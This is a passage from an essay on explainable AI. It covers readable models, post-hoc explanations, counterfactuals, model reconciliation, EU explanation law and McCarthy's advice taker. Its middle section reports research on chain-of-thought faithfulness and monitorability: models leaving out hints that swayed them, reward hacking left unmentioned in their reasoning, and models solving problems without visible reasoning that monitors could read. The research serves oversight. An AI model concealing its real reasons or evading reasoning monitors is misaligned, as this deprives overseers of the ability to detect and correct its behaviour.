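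Selecting causes makes it possible to hide some, which matters more in a bank than in a conversation between friends. If the formula also deducted points for Marta's postcode, the bank could truthfully tell her about her debt and leave the postcode out. Her question should therefore determine which causes she hears about, and an auditor needs access to the rest.

### Models that people can read

A developer can avoid much of this trouble by building a model that people can read. Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes in more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. From data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS produced this alternative:

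- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

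where λ is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce errors by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can discard most of them without checking each one, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

Rudin also gives practical reasons for using readable models. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. In a readable model, they could see the omission at once and allow for it.

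She argues that, contrary to common belief, readable models need not be less accurate. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The researchers gained much more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

### Explaining a model after the fact

Many developers instead keep a complicated model and use a second method to explain its output. Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame. It needs a reference point, such as the average applicant, who scores 19 points more than Marta. In a formula that simply adds its terms, the contribution of an input is its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the average:

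- income: 1 × (40 − 38) = +2
- debt: −2 × (8 − 5) = −6
- years in current job: 3 × (1 − 6) = −15

The contributions add up to −19. In more complicated models, an input's contribution can depend on which inputs were counted before it. A popular method called SHAP deals with this by averaging the contribution over every possible order of the inputs.

Another popular method, LIME, extracts "simplified, local explanations from black-box classifiers" (*Contrastive Explanation*, 2018). LIME makes many slightly altered copies of Marta's application and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies most like her application more heavily, and reports the formula's weights. For images, similar methods cover up one region at a time and highlight those that change the result most.

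Rudin objects that the simple formula is a different model. If it matches the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which are which. Even a formula that always matches can mislead. Age and criminal history correlate with race in American data, so an explanation model could reproduce a tool's predictions by using race even if the tool itself did not. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of depending on race. Highlighted images show which parts of a picture the network used, but not how it used them. In one of her examples, the same parts of a dog photograph are highlighted as evidence for both "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

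Explanation methods also give conflicting explanations of the same models. *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (Swamy, Frej and Käser, 2023) cites comparisons covering more than 50 methods, which found that the disagreement was strong and systematic. When experts had to choose between explanations, they mostly preferred those that fitted what they already believed.

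A counterfactual explanation does not need the second model. It describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Marta would have reached 30 points with €1,500 less debt, €3,000 more income or one more year in her job. Attribution identifies her short time in the job as the main reason for the decision, but she may be able to pay off €1,500 by the summer. An applicant may want to know why she was refused or what she could change, and a bank that offers only one kind of explanation may not answer her question.

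Acting on a counterfactual can have side effects. If Marta moves to a job that pays €43,000, her years in the current job drop to zero and she still scores 27. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) therefore separates counterfactual explanation from algorithmic recourse, which accounts for such dependencies when searching for the easiest set of actions that would work.

### How far Rudin's argument reaches

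Rudin argues that an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the model and nobody would need the original. That holds for an explanation meant to replace the model in every case. A counterfactual about Marta claims much less, and the bank can check it exactly by running the software with €6,500 of debt. Rudin also objects that the smallest change differs from person to person and that counterfactuals cannot account for facts outside the database. These problems limit how useful a counterfactual is, but it can still be true.

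Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mostly from tables of meaningful facts, such as ages, debts and prior arrests. She is hopeful about images too, but no list of rules can summarise a contract or hold a conversation. Swamy and colleagues share her distrust of explanations added afterwards, but they expect developers to keep using large neural networks because of what these can do, so they propose making the networks partly readable. In their InterpretCC design, one part of the network selects a few groups of inputs, and separate smaller networks then process only those groups. Inputs that were not selected cannot affect the result, so people can be sure which inputs the network used. However, each smaller network may be as opaque as an ordinary one, so Rudin's complaint about the husky still applies inside it.

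Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for the kind of decision Marta faces, one based on a handful of facts about a person. Rudin suggests that companies selling an opaque model for high-stakes decisions should at least have to report how accurate a readable one would be. This would show, in each case, whether the opaque model is any more accurate.

### Correcting only the difference

Unlike the methods so far, which start from the model, model reconciliation starts from what the person expects. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* in response to what they call the "soliloquy" of earlier planning systems, which explained themselves entirely in their own terms. Kambhampati's rescue robot, which tells its commander only that the shortest path is blocked, comes from this line of work. The method uses three models. As in that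 example, M is how the system actually decides and M_h is how the person believes it decides. The third, M̃_h, is the system's estimate of M_h, which it needs because it can't observe the person's beliefs directly.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) counts a correction to the person's model, M_h, as an explanation only if the robot's best plan then also looks best to the person. The system searches through possible corrections to find one. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), the idea does not depend on how the models are represented, so it can be tried on a loan decision.

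Suppose Marta believes that the bank counts all nine years she has worked and that the pass mark is 28. She expects a score of 40 − 16 + 27 = 51, so the refusal baffles her. The bank has estimated her beliefs correctly and tries out the possible corrections to them.

| Correction | Score she would expect | Pass mark she would expect | Decision she would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 28 | Approval |
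| Pass mark only | 51 | 30 | Approval |
| Years only | 27 | 28 | Refusal |
| Both | 27 | 30 | Refusal |

The smallest correction that would be enough is to say that the bank counts only years in the current job. This is contrastive and brief, as Miller recommends, and it doesn't require explaining how credit scoring works.

An explanation can be sufficient for one decision but leave a false belief that causes problems later. Marta still believes that the pass mark is 28, so she may pay off €500, apply again with 28 points and be refused a second time. The method also relies on M̃_h being accurate. If the bank wrongly assumes that Marta knows how it counts years, it will conclude that she expected the refusal and needs no explanation. And when several corrections are equally small, the theory gives no way to choose between them, although people value them differently.

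The system corrects the person, but if the bank's record of Marta's debt is wrong, she should be correcting the bank. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) gives the user a more active role by treating their contrastive question as a new constraint on the problem. For example, "why not go through the other corridor?" becomes a request for a plan that uses that corridor.

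### Whether explanations improve decisions

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average benefit from explanations in studies up to mid-2023. Three experiments published in 2021 help to explain why.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020, published 2021) paired participants with an AI about as accurate as they were and tested the pairs on three datasets. The pairs beat both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. In terms of the steroid-warning example, users kept more of the right answers but corrected fewer of the wrong ones.

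Showing people how a model works does not always help them judge its predictions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its workings or did not. Across experiments with 3,800 people, those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. This counts against Rudin's expectation that readable models help people notice errors, although her examples concern developers and auditors with time to study a model, while these participants were estimating one price after another.

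The third experiment, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, used what they call cognitive forcing, such as making people decide before they could see the AI's advice. This reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) note in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* that people also disliked it.

Their newer study, from a 2025 conference, tested a gentler remedy on 628 people choosing suitable exercise for others. One model worked out the best choice and a second predicted what an average person would choose. The software then explained only the differences between the two choices, in wording supplied by a language model. Participants who received these explanations became better at the task without the AI than those who received ordinary ones, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate.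 A randomly chosen alternative seemed to work less well than a predicted one, but the difference was only marginally significant. The design comes close to model reconciliation with an average person in place of Marta. It is the best experimental support here for explaining differences, though Buçinca and colleagues measured only short-term learning.

Motivation also matters, because a person who gains nothing from checking the AI has little reason to read even an excellent explanation. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people rely too much on AI partly because the usual set-up gives them the wrong incentives. In an experiment with 180 participants, changing the incentives significantly reduced overreliance and improved the joint result.

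In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately. In most conditions, people with AI help were less accurate than the AI alone, which scored 0.8, and they took longer than people without help. The study covered only one narrow task, but its result fits the pattern from the meta-analysis that when the AI is more accurate than people, they override some of its correct answers even when given an explanation.

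### Explanations that teach

Marta needs an explanation once, but a loan officer who sees hundreds of cases could learn from the explanations. They should then be judged by how well the officer decides without help, as in Michie's ultra-strong criterion.

In a 2020 study of helpful and harmful explanations, Ai and four colleagues used the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. During training, half the participants saw explanations based on these rules, and the other half saw only which moves were correct. The main analysis covered 58 adults with middling initial scores, 29 in each group.

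The explanations helped people find wins in two moves (p = 0.028). The rule for these wins was short: make a move that gives you two lines, each with two marks and a free third square, while your opponent has no such line. The explanations made no difference for wins in one move, and people did worse on wins in three moves after studying them (p = 0.005). The rule for wins in three moves describes a chain of moves and replies, and takes seven clauses to write out in full.

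The researchers explain this with a "cognitive window". An explanation harms people if it contains more than they can learn, and does not help if applying it takes as much effort as solving the problem unaided. The researchers estimated from participants' descriptions of their strategies that the adults could learn two clauses and a group of students could learn four. The general warning is better supported than these exact numbers, which come from the same experiment they are meant to explain. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect.

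The order of teaching may matter more than the wording. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people without a programming background to sort fruit by weight using a balance scale. Some learned to merge two sorted rows before learning to sort a jumbled one, while others learned in the reverse order. Half of each group also received machine-made explanations of merging. Among the 79 people analysed, those who learned merging first sorted significantly better (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task.

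Someone must also check that what an explanation teaches is correct. In the 2025 trial with electrical circuits, Ai and colleagues reviewed the explanations that language-model judges had rated most highly. For one task, they had to reject several because they ignored the circuit's structure. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) argue in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI* that if a model has picked up a coincidence in its data, an explanation may teach that coincidence to the user, who will then feel that they understand.

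### Concepts that people lack

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that detects a pattern in two years of Marta's card payments. The pattern predicts missed repayments well but matches no concept people have a word for, so it is hard to explain the decision in a way that is both faithful and understandable. "Your payments fit pattern 417" would be faithful but useless to Marta, while "Your spending is erratic" would be easy to understand but might be false. A language model could write either sentence fluently, but whether its text reflects the real process is a separate problem.

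One solution is to teach the missing concept. In the Island Game, participants first learned what a "pair" is (two marks in a line with the third square free), which made the two-move rule short enough to use. The sorting experiment suggests the same approach, since people did better on the harder task after learning part of it. King wants AI systems that do science to model what a particular scientist already knows and adapt their teaching to it. Scientists might spend months learning a new concept if it led to discoveries, but it would be unreasonable to ask that of someone applying for a loan.

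Ai and colleagues leave open how to show that something cannot be explained at all. The bank can still give Marta a counterfactual, but "with different card payments, we would have approved you" would not help her much. If a readable model is nearly as accurate, Rudin's argument applies and the bank should use that model. If none is, the bank must choose between accuracy and being able to give reasons, and it should not hide that choice behind a plausible-sounding explanation.

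### Results without reasons

Carnegie Mellon philosopher Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has long accepted treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century, and lithium for mood disorders for decades, without knowing how either drug worked. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so London would rather rely on careful tests of a tool's accuracy than on a convincing explanation of how it works.

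Many tools can be useful without explaining their decisions. The women in the Swedish mammography trial benefited from better detection whether or not anyone could explain the software's risk scores. A patient would be foolish to choose a less accurate test just because it explained its results.

Testing can miss problems, however. Rudin cites researchers who found that their neural network for reading X-rays was using the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine rather than anything about the patient's body. Such a network could pass a test at one hospital and fail at another with different equipment. Testing it at the second hospital too, as London could propose, would reveal the failure, but knowing what the network relies on lets developers find the problem before it affects patients.

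The comparison with aspirin works less well for Marta. Patients who take aspirin can report whether the pain went away, but the bank never learns whether Marta would have repaid a loan it did not give her. It can check its approvals against outcomes, but it can only estimate how many of its refusals were mistakes. Marta also needs the reason for her refusal so that she can find errors in her own case, which average accuracy cannot reveal. If the bank still lists a debt she paid off last year, she can discover the error only by learning that the debt counted against her.

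### What European law demands

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions. Rudin complained in 2018 that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate or faithful. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since answered much of this question.

In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, which rules out a justification invented afterwards. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might suffice to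 tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

This right applies to decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign the refusal.

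Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Marta could ask the bank what part the software played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article does not apply where other EU law already gives her the same right.

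Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements and from the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, but a delay to the rules on what counts as high-risk could also delay Marta's right.

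## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real reasons

Suppose the clinic replaces its steroid-warning software with a language model. The physician can now ask why it raised a warning and get a fluent answer, but she can't tell from the fluency whether the answer describes what produced the warning.

Three kinds of text could serve as a model's reasons. Many models write out reasoning before they answer. A model can also write an explanation afterwards, when the physician asks for one. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside the network while it runs and write their own account of the computation. There is more reason to expect reasoning written beforehand to be faithful than a later explanation, because each word becomes input for the words that follow and so can affect the answer, while a later explanation comes after the model has given its decision.

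### Testing with a hint

Researchers cannot look up a model's real reasons and compare them with the stated ones. Instead, they plant a cause that they control. In the clinic, the test would go like this:

1. Give the model the same patient's case many times and count how often it decides against a warning.
2. Add a hint, such as "The head of the clinic thinks no warning is needed", and run the case as many times again.
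3. Keep the case only if the hint changed the decisions.
4. Look at the runs with the hint in which the model decided against a warning, and count how often its reasoning mentions the head of the clinic.

If the reasoning mentions only the low dose and the short course of treatment, it has left out something that made a difference.

With invented numbers, suppose the model decides against a warning in 3 of 30 runs without the hint and in 21 of 30 with it. The effect of the hint is

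TE = p₁ − p₀ = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of runs without a warning when the hint is present and absent. About 3 of the 21 decisions would have come out the same way anyway, so even a perfectly faithful model might mention the hint in only 18 of them.

Chance can also make a useless hint look effective. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that if a hint does nothing, p₁ will still be higher than p₀ about half the time. The model then scores worse for not mentioning a hint that had no influence on it. In one of their tests at OpenAI, such cases made reasoning falsely appear to become less revealing late in training. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a hint works and calculate the score from the rest.

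Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this style of test in 2023. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added a bias to the prompt, for instance by attributing an answer to an expert or by giving worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The bias changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention it in their written reasoning.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Yanda Chen repeated the test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before answering. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a physician shouldn't take length as a sign that the reasoning is complete. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved the rates a little,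 then stopped helping. The researchers also studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learned to do this with the hints mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

### Twelve newer models

Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each kind. The hints included a professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, and a leaked answer key.

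Across 12 models, the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. The low figures from 2025 are not typical of every reasoning model, but even the best model left out the hint in about a tenth of its influenced answers.

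But a user may see only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer the hint suggested.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
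| Neither | 11.8% |

In 92.5% of cases, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the most faithful reasoning in the first study, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer. A physician would usually need to see the reasoning, not just the answer, to learn that the head of the clinic's opinion had come up.

The exact percentages are less reliable than this general pattern. The keywords included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in long reasoning for unrelated reasons. Reasoning can also mention a professor without acknowledging that the model followed the professor's opinion. An AI judge in the first study rated professor hints among the least often acknowledged, at 53.9%, but in the keyword count they were the most openly acknowledged, missing from only 2.4% of cases. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9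 percentage points apart. For professor hints, agreement between methods was as low as κ = 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A single faithfulness score is therefore a poor guide to how openly a model will reason in a particular clinic.

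A hint test also covers only the cause that the researchers planted. A model that mentions the head of the clinic might still be swayed by the patient's surname. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer at all. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or rephrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer without half of its reasoning, the missing half was probably not needed. The influence of the reasoning varied greatly from task to task.

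### Tracing the computation

Researchers can also check a stated reason against what happens inside the network. One method uses a probe, a small program that learns to predict the model's final answer from its internal numbers. Young cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who used probes to show that a model's answer is often fixed early, though it keeps producing text that reads as if the answer were still open, which they call "Reasoning Theater". A probe shows that information about the answer is present, but showing that the model uses it requires a further experiment.

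With tracing, researchers go further and try to reconstruct the steps of the computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the sum, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

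The explanation was correct arithmetic that a child could learn from, but it did not describe what the network had done. The model had learned to add during training and had separately learned how people explain addition, and nothing ensured that its explanation would match its method.

The researchers trace a computation by building a substitute for parts of the network from more readable components called features. One feature might become active for numbers ending in 6. The researchers map which features strengthen or weaken which others, then suppress some features in the original network and check whether its output changes as the map predicts.

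Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here, because the substitute model does not reproduce the original perfectly. The experiments on the original network partly answer that objection, but only for the features tested. People also have to decide what each feature stands for. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts could take hours. The method can therefore show that a model's account is false in a particular case, as it did for the sum, but not that thousands of words of reasoning are faithful.

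### How training changes the reasoning

Even if a model's written reasoning is informative today, the next round of training may make it less so. Korbak and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reasoning may drift away from readable language as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. Rewarding the reasoning itself may make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches decisions. Even rewarding final answers for looking good could affect the reasoning, because the same parts of the network may produce both.

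Google measured this kind of damage in a small training run that was not part of any product. The run put direct pressure on the model's reasoning, and the share of reward hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end (Gemini 4 safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng 2026). Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the reasoning, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change.

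OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally let automated graders see its models' written reasoning during some of their training. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis that this did not make the reasoning less informative to observers. According to the review, Anthropic has made the same mistake. These findings don't contradict Google's, since the amount and kind of training pressure may matter.

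In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues looked at the other stages of building a model. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning what it is doing. They measured it indirectly, by how well a model can control what appears in its reasoning and how well it solves problems without writing any reasoning. The second measure is relevant because a model has to put some of the work into the text when a problem is too hard to solve without writing, and a reader can then find that work there. If the model can solve the problem without writing, the text may contain none of the real work.

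They found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word (strictly, the token, which may be part of a word) that actually came next, and N is the number of words. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Some changes to the design of the network also improved reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models, meanwhile, could increase control over the reasoning.

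This is awkward for developers because the first stage of training aims to lower perplexity, and they cannot easily give that up to keep the reasoning informative. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to reason without writing, and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models.

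Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect but conclude that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Both measures concern what a model can do, and a model that could work silently may still write out useful reasoning. There is also more direct evidence. *astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's own report on GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour in standard tests than that of earlier models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra can solve contest problems this way that take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve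 those that take at most six.

More reassuringly, OpenAI found in March 2026 that models had surprisingly little control over their written reasoning. In two families of downloadable models, control decreased with further training and longer reasoning. But Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro already had strong control when Google released it, which nobody knew because the test did not yet exist.

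Developers can also train models to write reasoning that is more informative about their output, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes one method. To check whether the gains came merely from writing more, the researchers also trained models with a reward for length. On safety tests, their method made the reasoning both shorter and easier to monitor, while the reward for length brought no improvement. After 50 steps of the length training, 179 of 800 attempts never finished.

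This shows that the decline in monitorability is not inevitable, but the method doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Reasoning can help an observer predict an answer and still give the wrong cause. For example, an observer who reads "The dose is low, so no warning is needed" can predict the decision perfectly, even if the model made it because of the head of the clinic.

### People also give false reasons

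A defender of language models can reply that people are no better at reporting their real reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked. This is much the same experiment as the hint test, with position as the hint.

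The reply is a good answer to anyone who would reject language models for a fault that physicians share, but it does not make the models' explanations more reliable. A hospital has other ways to judge a physician, such as her record and her colleagues' opinions, and her blind spots affect only her own patients. A model may repeat the same hidden bias in thousands of clinics it advises. Researchers can also run a model on the same case hundreds of times, with and without the hint, which they can't do with a physician who remembers the patient. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more evidence about a model than about a physician.

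Another reply is that an explanation only has to be checkable. A mathematician can verify a proof without knowing how anyone found it. Similarly, the physician can look up whether steroids raise blood sugar and whether her patient has diabetes. If both are true, she has a good reason to reconsider the prescription, however the network produced its answer.

Guan and colleagues argue that complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement for monitoring, and difficult or impossible to measure. For example, a model that multiplies long numbers may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is then not completely faithful, but a reader who knows the multiplication table can still follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) instead measures whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. Guan, Wang and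 colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that asking the model further questions can also help with monitoring.

For some tasks, a developer can make the reasoning faithful by design. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a short program, and running the program produces the answer. Anyone can inspect the steps that led to it. The translation could still be wrong or biased, and many questions cannot be expressed as programs.

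Checkable reasons are enough when the physician wants to know whether this warning is right and can verify everything that matters, but not when the model cites some true facts and omits others. Suppose it warns about steroids more often for patients with foreign surnames but always cites their blood sugar. Every warning might pass her check, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared many patients. Marta, the loan applicant, would have the same problem if the bank mentioned her debt but not that it had also counted her postcode against her.

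Faithfulness also matters when the physician wants to correct the model. If its stated reason for a warning is a high dose, she may tell it that her clinic considers such doses safe. But if the dose did not contribute to the warning, the model may give the same warning for her next patient.

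## Teaching a machine by giving it advice

Suppose the physician's software gives her its real reasons for a warning and she disagrees with them. She can respond in several ways, and some leave the software much more to work out than others.

| Response | What she does | What remains to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Label | She marks this warning as wrong | Which facts about the patient made it wrong |
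| Reward | She gives the week's warnings three stars out of five | Which warnings cost the two stars, and why |
| Demonstration | She lets the software record how she treats 50 patients | What her choices have in common |
| Command | She tells it to close this warning | Nothing, but the next patient will trigger the same one |
| Reprogramming | She has an engineer rewrite part of the code | Nothing, but the engineer must know which part |
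| Advice | She tells it not to warn about short courses of steroids if someone monitors the patient's blood sugar | How this fits with everything else it goes by |

Advice is a general statement about future cases, so the physician's one sentence also covers patients she has not yet met. She can give this advice without knowing how the software works.

An expert who can read a program's explanation may still have no way to correct the program. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that checked chest X-rays for Covid and gave its reasons in words. A senior radiologist reviewed 30 results and found the explanation sufficient in 17. In 11 of the other 13 cases, the radiologist explained what was wrong, for instance that the program had not mentioned a cloudy area in the upper right lung, but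 the program had no means of using this feedback.

### The advice taker

The idea of a program that could use such remarks is almost as old as AI research. In *Programs with Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1959) proposed an "advice taker" that people could improve just by making statements to it. The program would store the statements as sentences in a formal language and draw immediate conclusions from them. If a conclusion was an instruction, the program would carry it out. McCarthy said a program had common sense if it could draw enough of these conclusions by itself from what people told it and what it already knew.

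Programs that learned from experience already existed. Arthur Samuel's checkers program adjusted how much weight it gave to different factors in a position, and played differently when it reached a position from which it had lost before. But Samuel had anticipated these kinds of change when he wrote it. McCarthy doubted that any existing scheme could discover something as abstract as "the opposition", a strategic principle of the game. He thought a system with human-like intelligence would need at least five features:

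1. It can represent any behaviour.
2. People can express interesting changes in its behaviour simply.
3. It can improve everything except its most routine behaviour, including the way it improves.
4. It recognises partial success, because clear successes are rare on hard problems.
5. It can create subroutines, which are pieces of procedure that it can reuse as units.

McCarthy argued that in a network of artificial nerve cells, or in ordinary program code, a small and interesting change in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in the representation. He compared this to randomly altering the blueprints for a human body, which would usually produce a wart or parts that did not meet. In his Turing Award lecture, he argued that all schemes for storing knowledge as program code run into similar difficulties when someone tries to combine separate pieces of it. The physician's software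 has the same problem if it is a neural network, because no single number in it represents "short courses are acceptable".

His solution was to teach machines as people teach each other, mostly with declarative sentences that describe a situation and a few imperatives that say what the speaker wants. He granted that a procedure made of imperatives runs faster and assumes no previous knowledge. But a declarative sentence can draw on what the system already knows and has consequences that the speaker doesn't need to spell out. Its meaning also depends less on when someone says it, which makes it easier to add an afterthought.

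McCarthy concluded that before a program can learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it". This does not hold in general, since neural networks learn to recognise faces although nobody could tell them how in sentences. It is still a good rule for designing systems that people can correct, because such a system needs some form in which one sentence makes one change. Baskar and colleagues note that Michie, whose ultra-strong criterion requires a machine to teach people what it has learned, saw his own approach as the reverse of McCarthy's.

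### Elaboration tolerance

In *Elaboration Tolerance*, McCarthy (2003) named the property that an advice taker needs. A representation is elaboration tolerant if people can change it to allow for new facts without starting again. He illustrated this with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people, and the cannibals eat the missionaries if they ever outnumber them on either bank.

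Textbooks usually describe each stage of the puzzle by the number of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so it begins at 331 and ends at 000. There are only 32 combinations (4 × 4 × 2), which a student can write a program to search. If we add that there is one oar on each bank and that the boat needs both oars to carry two people, a human solver can read the sentence and start on the new puzzle. But the programmer has to design a new representation, because the three numbers don't record where the oars are.

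McCarthy lists about 20 such variants. In one of them, a missionary is Jesus Christ, who can walk across the water. A programmer could find the formula that limits the boat to two people and change it to leave Jesus out of the count, but would need to know exactly how the formula is written. McCarthy calls this "education by brain surgery".

The oar example also shows why ordinary logic is not enough. In ordinary logic, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. But people who hear only about the boat conclude that it is ready to use, then withdraw that conclusion when they learn that an oar is missing. Logicians call this nonmonotonic reasoning. The physician's advice requires it too, because her exception must cancel some warnings while leaving the general rule about steroids and diabetes in place for everyone else.

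McCarthy wanted a logical language as tolerant as English combined with the background knowledge of its speakers. He admitted he did not know how to write a version of the puzzle that could accommodate even most of his variants.

### Advice for systems that learn from data

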